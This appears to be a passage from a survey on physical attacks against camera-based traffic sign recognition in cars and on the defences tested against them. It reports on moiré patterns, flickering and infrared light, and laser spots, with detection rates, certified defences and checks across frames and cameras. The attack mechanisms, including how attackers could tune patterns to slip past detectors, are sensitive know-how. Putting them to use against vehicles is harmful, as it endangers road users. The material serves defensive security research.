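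Cars on sale have misread their surroundings without any attacker. *bAdvertisement* describes a case in which a Tesla mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a halt, and another in which a Tesla mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. The first case shows that a falsely detected stop sign can make a production car brake, which the dashboard tests by Ma and colleagues could not show.

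In 2021, Nassi and colleagues wrote that the sign attacks in earlier studies had not appeared outside research. They thought this was because the attacks required a deep understanding of the target system and an attacker close to the sign. Stickers have become easier to make since then, but attacks that use synchronised lamps or infrared patterns still require special equipment and preparation.

An attack with light would also be hard to recognise afterwards, because light, unlike a sticker, leaves no evidence once the lamp or projector is off. If the car stored only its final reading and not the camera image, an investigator might be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary error like the one with the Burger King sign.

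## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Of the defences researchers have tested on physical attacks, a filter that blocks infrared light worked best. It stopped every infrared misreading in a direct comparison, but it also removes light that some cars rely on for night vision. Software detectors have caught between 55% and 99% of attacked images, but their designers did not test them against an attacker who knew how the detectors worked. The most promising defences against moiré and missing rows are based on how cameras work, and their value against an attack has only been calculated so far.

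### Filters in front of the sensor

An optical low-pass filter blurs fine stripes before the pixels sample them. One common design splits each point of light into two points side by side. If these are one pixel apart, stripes with a frequency of f cycles per pixel keep |cos(πf)| of their contrast:

| Stripe period in the image | Contrast left |
|---|---|
| 2.1 pixels | 7% |
| 2.33 pixels | 22% |
| 4 pixels | 71% |
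| 10 pixels | 95% |

In the earlier example, the stripes repeated every 2.1 pixels at 20 metres and produced wide orange and blue bands. With this filter, the bands would almost disappear, but the image would also be less sharp. If the strokes of a distant number were two pixels wide and two pixels apart, they would lose 29% of their contrast, so the car might have to get slightly closer to read the number.

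A low-pass filter in the camera can prevent some moiré, so Niu and colleagues go too far in calling moiré unavoidable on the grounds that it results from how a camera forms an image. Nobody appears to have tested a camera with this filter against a moiré attack. The nearest evidence is that the hidden figures made by Pan and colleagues faded when the camera was out of focus.

Direct evidence supports infrared-blocking filters. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues recorded their spinning infrared display with the same sensor, with and without a filter. Two classifiers misread the sign in every image taken without the filter but read every image correctly with it, with an average confidence of about 93%. The filter should also stop attacks that use infrared lasers and lamps, whatever recogniser the car uses, because it removes the light they depend on.

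The main drawback is worse night vision. Zimmer and colleagues also expect the defence to be expensive, because each car has several cameras, but they do not give a price. Cars already on the road would need new hardware.

*A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) suggests, as a compromise, a removable filter that the camera could use by day and move aside at night. The filter would help on overcast days, when infrared attacks have worked, but the camera would be unprotected in the dark, when infrared light has the most effect.

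Zimmer and colleagues also tried putting infrared-absorbing film on the signs themselves. It made the signs considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light.

### Changes to the sensor

Flickering light can't produce stripes in images from a camera with a global shutter, as laser tests by Köhler and colleagues confirmed. Guo and colleagues explain that a CMOS sensor needs extra storage elements for a global shutter, for example in each pixel, which is why cheaper rolling shutters remain common in cars. A flickering lamp could still tint the whole sign in some frames, but the tint would be a single colour instead of a pattern.

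Guo and colleagues also mention exposing the rows in a shuffled or random order. The lamp would then brighten rows scattered across the image, which would look more like noise than stripes. They did not test this, and they expect it to make the camera more expensive.

Starting the rows in a random order would probably also make moving objects look jagged. If a sensor takes 20 milliseconds to start all its rows and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, a sign 20 metres ahead and three metres to the side moves about four pixels across the image in that time. With an ordinary rolling shutter, the 75 rows that contain the sign start within 1.5 milliseconds, so the sign leans by only about 0.3 pixels. With a random order, neighbouring rows could be up to four pixels out of line.

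Changing the colour filter array is a weaker defence, because the RCCC and RCCB arrays that Kühr and colleagues list for cars can still produce false bands. Their clear pixels could help indirectly by collecting more visible light, which might make up for some of the light lost to an infrared-blocking filter. Nobody appears to have tested either array against these attacks.

### Shielding and missing rows

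Shielding weakens radio interference, but passing a standard test doesn't prove that a device has enough shielding. Security Boulevard's *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes radio attacks that reached a lidar's internal circuits despite strict compatibility testing. This result doesn't establish how much shielding a camera needs.

A check for missing rows should need fewer resources. The receiver already detects which rows have failed, but it closes the gaps they leave. If it left the gaps open, the processor could fill each one by averaging the row two above and the row two below, which have the same colour filters as the missing row. On an evenly coloured part of a sign, the result would be almost exactly right.

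This would repair isolated losses but not the loss of a whole sign. If interference destroyed all 75 rows containing the sign, the processor would have nothing to fill them with. The car would at least detect that part of the image was missing, and could ignore that frame or warn the driver. These benefits are inferred from the way rows go missing and still need testing on a real camera.

### Looking for moiré in the raw image

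Raw data could reveal a moiré attack because false colour bands usually arise during demosaicing. In the example with stripes every 2.1 pixels, the raw values swing between about 0 and 200 from one column to the next. On the flat red or white areas of a real sign, neighbouring pixels of the same colour have similar values. Software could therefore flag a sign if areas that should be flat contain strong detail near the finest the pixel grid can record.

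Electronic speed limit signs could cause false alarms. If a sign's points of light are one or two centimetres apart, they are one or two pixels apart in the image from a camera 20 metres away with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The check would have to distinguish a genuine electronic sign from an attacker's pattern.

Removing moiré after demosaicing is riskier. Existing programs are designed to make photographs look natural, and they might remove a false figure, make it cleaner, or smooth away real lettering. A better demosaicing algorithm avoids some of the false colour, but the existing algorithm may be difficult to replace if the manufacturer has built it into the chip. No one knows how well either method would work against a hidden traffic sign.

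### Detecting stripes and infrared light

Researchers have tested four detectors on real images of attacked signs. Each one looks for traces of a particular kind of attack.

| Trace | Test images | Attacked images detected | False alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes from a flickering lamp | Road tests | 95.9% | 1.5% |
| Grain from an infrared laser | Outdoors by day | 96% | 2.7% |
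| Grain from an infrared laser | Outdoors at night | 92% | 6.7% |
| Magenta around an overexposed area | Tests of the spinning display | 55–99% | less than 0.01% |
| Too many shapes on the sign | Stationary camera | 98% | none in 54 images |
| Too many shapes on the sign | Moving car | 75% | 3.4% |

The stripe detector is part of GhostBuster, the defence in the journal version of the GhostStripe paper. Where two coloured stripes meet, the colour changes in the same direction across the whole width of the sign. The software counts the rows where this happens and raises an alarm if they make up more than 10% of the sign's height. It ignores the top and bottom fifths of the sign, where horizontal borders could look like stripes.

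Guo and colleagues also trained a neural network to do the same job. It detected every attack in simulated images but only 73.8% of those in real ones. The simpler method did less than one percentage point worse on real images than on simulated ones, so they chose it. A detector's score on simulated attacks can be a poor guide to its performance on the road.

Sato and colleagues detect laser light by first selecting areas with the false colours that infrared produces in their camera. They then check these areas for speckle, the fine grain typical of laser light. Each of their two test sets had 75 clean and 75 attacked images, so the 2.7% daytime false alarm rate means two of the 75 clean images. With so few images, the true rate could be as high as about 9%. The false colours differ between cameras and between day and night, so a manufacturer would have to measure them for each camera model.

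This detector would probably miss the infrared pattern that Zimmer and colleagues projected, because they used a lamp, whose light has no strong speckle. They could not test this because the detector's code was not available.

The magenta detector uses the colour shift that Wang et al. reported in 2021. It finds overexposed areas and counts the very bright red, green and blue pixels around them. If red and blue both outnumber green, it raises an alarm. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues got two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images, but those images came from their own test scenes. Roads also have tail lights and illuminated advertising, which could cause more false alarms. Detection ranged from 55% for a 20-centimetre display to 99% for a stop sign at night.

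Zimmer and colleagues instead detect their infrared attack by counting shapes. The attack adds many small squares to a sign, so they run Segment Anything, a general program for outlining objects in pictures, and raise an alarm if it finds too many shapes. The method works less well from a moving car, probably because distant signs are small in the image. They also seem to have set the alarm thresholds on the same images they used to test the method, which tends to make a detector look better than it is.

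### False alarms and informed attackers

Even a low false alarm rate is a problem if attacks are rare. Suppose one sign in a million is under attack. A detector with the laser detector's daytime rates would raise about 27,000 false alarms per million signs, and at most one real one. At the rate measured for the magenta detector, it would raise about 74 false alarms. A car therefore can't brake or hand control to the driver at every alarm.

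Discarding a suspicious reading is safer, but it can help the attacker, because a car that ignores an altered stop sign behaves as if the sign were hidden. A detector therefore needs a fallback, such as a repaired image, a second camera or a map.

The results also do not show how well the detectors would work against attackers who know about them. Such an attacker could include the detector in the search for a pattern and keep only those that mislead the recogniser without raising an alarm. Sato and colleagues note that defences without a mathematical guarantee are generally vulnerable to adapted attacks, but they did not test their laser detector against one.

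The shape detector, for example, would presumably find fewer shapes to count in a pattern with fewer squares. In simulation, Zimmer and colleagues could still make a classifier report some wrong sign in about 90% of cases with a sixth of the usual number of squares. They did not report testing such patterns against the detector.

### Smoothing and retraining

General-purpose defences don't look for a particular trace, but they have been less effective. Zimmer and colleagues simulated their infrared attack in near darkness and measured how often it produced any wrong sign:

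| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean signs read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98.8% |
| Smoothing over a small area | 61.8% | 96.6% |
| Smoothing over a larger area | 67.7% | 95.4% |
| Retraining on attacked images | 62.9% | 98.7% |

Smoothing recalculates pixel values from the surrounding pixels, which removes some of the attacker's pattern but also some of the sign's detail. Retraining hardly affected recognition of clean signs, but the attack still succeeded in almost two thirds of cases.

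Retraining also depends on knowing the attack in advance. Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition*, trained recognisers on images altered by infrared spots, laser lines, shadows or projected graffiti. Training on all four gave noticeably better protection across them than training on only one, but average accuracy was still 13.8 percentage points lower than with the image repair system they proposed.

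A different recogniser can sometimes help. In tests by Sato and colleagues, a YOLO detector trained on everyday objects read a stop sign correctly at three of four distances despite the laser. But the stop sign was the only traffic sign it could recognise, so it could not misclassify it as another sign. All three detectors tested on a speed limit sign failed at every distance.

### Repairing the image

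Repair software tries to restore the image of a sign before it reaches the recogniser, which stays unchanged. Cao and colleagues' system, SafeSign, combines several views of the same sign, because a part that is unclear in one may be clearer in another. They tested it with three recognisers and 3,000 images of each of the four kinds of light attack. Repair raised average accuracy on these images from about 40% to 94.7%, and changed accuracy on clean signs by less than 0.5%.

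SafeSign needed about six views to work well. At 30 frames a second, a car records six frames in 0.2 seconds, but these are so similar that the system might have to wait longer for useful differences. The test may also have been easier than a real drive, because Cao and colleagues generated the attacked images on a computer and drew the views at random from pictures of the same type of sign. If the light fell on different places in different pictures, one view could show parts of the sign that the light covered in another. On a road, a fixed lamp would cover the same part of the sign in every view.

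GhostBuster also repairs images, using a neural network trained to turn striped signs into clean ones. After repair, the classifier correctly classified 70.8% of the real images it had previously misclassified. It also classified all the clean images correctly after they passed through the network, so a false alarm should do little harm.

Guo and colleagues then ran the whole system on the recorded drives. With GhostBuster, the classifier misread less than 20% of frames in 52.9% of the drives, and no frames in 5.8%. In almost half of the drives, it still misread at least a fifth of the frames. That could be enough to make a car that stores a sign after one detection store a false one. A car that waits for several matching readings would have a better chance of reading the sign correctly.

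On a computer of the kind used in self-driving cars, detection took 7.7 milliseconds and repair another 16.7. The total of 24.4 milliseconds is less than the time between two frames, and a car at 50 km/h travels only 34 centimetres in that time. Guo and colleagues suggest using repair as a temporary measure while the car alerts the driver.

### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence offers a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. PatchCleanser, which Sato and colleagues tested, is designed to counter attacks that alter only a small part of an image. It makes many copies of the image and masks different parts of each one, placing the masks so that any altered area up to a certain size is hidden in at least one copy. If the recogniser gives the same answer for every copy, PatchCleanser certifies that answer.

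The reasoning is that at least one copy contains none of the attacker's changes, so the attacker can't have influenced the answer for that copy, and all the others agree with it. But the guarantee holds only if the altered area fits under a mask and the recogniser can read the sign with the masks in place.

Sato and colleagues simulated laser spots about 10 pixels wide on sign images 60 pixels wide, and tested masks designed for altered areas of 9 and 12 pixels. The table gives the averages for stop and speed limit signs.

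| Images | Correct without defence | Correct, 9-pixel setting | Wrongly certified, 9-pixel setting | Correct, 12-pixel setting | Wrongly certified, 12-pixel setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 82% | 13% | 66% | 29% |
| Attacked | 29% | 4% | 54% | 4% | 71% |

On average across clean and attacked images, PatchCleanser certified a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases with the smaller setting and 50% with the larger one.

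The errors arose mainly because the masks hid the parts of the sign needed to identify it. Covering part of the "3" can make a 35 look like an 85, whereas a dog is usually still recognisable with a small part of its body covered. In one example, the classifier labelled all 36 masked copies of a stop sign "yield", and because the labels matched, PatchCleanser certified the wrong answer. The spots were also too big for the 9-pixel setting, which broke the first assumption, but size was not the main problem, since the 12-pixel setting increased the errors.

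One classifier read every stop sign attacked with the small laser spots correctly on its own, but read none correctly when PatchCleanser was added. PatchCleanser also gave 90% of the images a wrong certificate.

Even if recognisers could read masked signs, the size of the altered area would still be a problem. People can't see infrared light, so an attacker can enlarge the spot without making it more noticeable on the road. The pattern that Zimmer and colleagues used covers the whole sign, so masking all of it would leave nothing to read.

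### Agreement between frames

Requiring several matching frames should work well against moiré because the false bands change quickly with distance. In the earlier example, a hidden figure was clear over only 0.6 metres, or 1.3 frames at 50 km/h. If the car accepted a sign only after five matching frames in a row, it would accept this figure only when travelling below about 16 km/h. The check would add less than 0.2 seconds of delay. This is an inference from one simple pattern, and a more elaborate one might stay clear for longer.

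The same rule makes it easier to hide a real sign. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 60% of frames, and the car has 63 frames to detect it, as in the earlier example at 50 km/h. If the frames were independent, a car that needed one detection would almost certainly find the sign, but a car that needed five in a row would find it only about 32% of the time.

A more flexible rule would reduce this problem. If the car required five matching readings among any ten consecutive frames, it would find the sign at least 93% of the time under the same assumptions and still reject the brief moiré figure at 50 km/h.

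Neither rule would help much against the more stable light attacks. Zimmer and colleagues argue that checks for consistency over time will have limited effect on their infrared pattern, which produced the same false sign in nearly every frame of their best drive. GhostStripe2 was less stable, and a strict monitor for changing outputs caught it in most trials.

### Agreement between cameras and with maps

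A second camera with a different pixel size or focal length should also expose a moiré attack, because the hidden figure would not be clear in both cameras at the same time. Suppose the first camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and the second 2,200. At 21 metres, the first records the striped background as one even colour, so the figure is clear. The second records more than three and a half pairs of orange and blue bands across the same surface, which break the figure up. The second camera would show the figure most clearly at 23.1 metres.

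The car would have to compare images taken at the same moment. If it accepted a sign that either camera had seen at any time, the second camera would give the attacker another chance. This is again an inference, since no one has published a test of two cameras against a moiré attack.

Guo and colleagues expect that GhostStripe would usually fail against a second camera with different specifications, because the attacker designs the stripes for one camera. But a car with several cameras doesn't necessarily compare their results. For traffic lights, Baidu's Apollo system prioritises a telephoto camera and uses a wide-angle one as a backup. An attacker could concentrate on the telephoto camera, and GhostStripe worked better with longer focal lengths.

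Two cameras that both lack an infrared filter could record the same infrared pattern, so fitting a filter to only one of them would be more useful. If the unfiltered camera reported a speed limit of 120 and the filtered one 30, infrared light would be a likely cause. The car would keep one camera for night vision, but it would need a second camera, and the filtered one would read signs less well in the dark.

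Several cameras can also produce the same wrong reading if the attack does not depend on the camera. In their survey, Kühr and colleagues cite printed patterns that work against systems with several cameras.

A map does not depend on what any camera records, so it could help against any attack that changes how the car reads a permanent sign. Kühr and colleagues note that methods for combining camera images with map data already exist, but Guo and colleagues warn that detailed maps are expensive to create and keep up to date.

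Signs could also transmit their meaning by radio. Cao and colleagues mention such proposals but object to the cost of changing the signs. The car would need to verify that each message came from the road authority, or an attacker could send a false one without attacking the camera.
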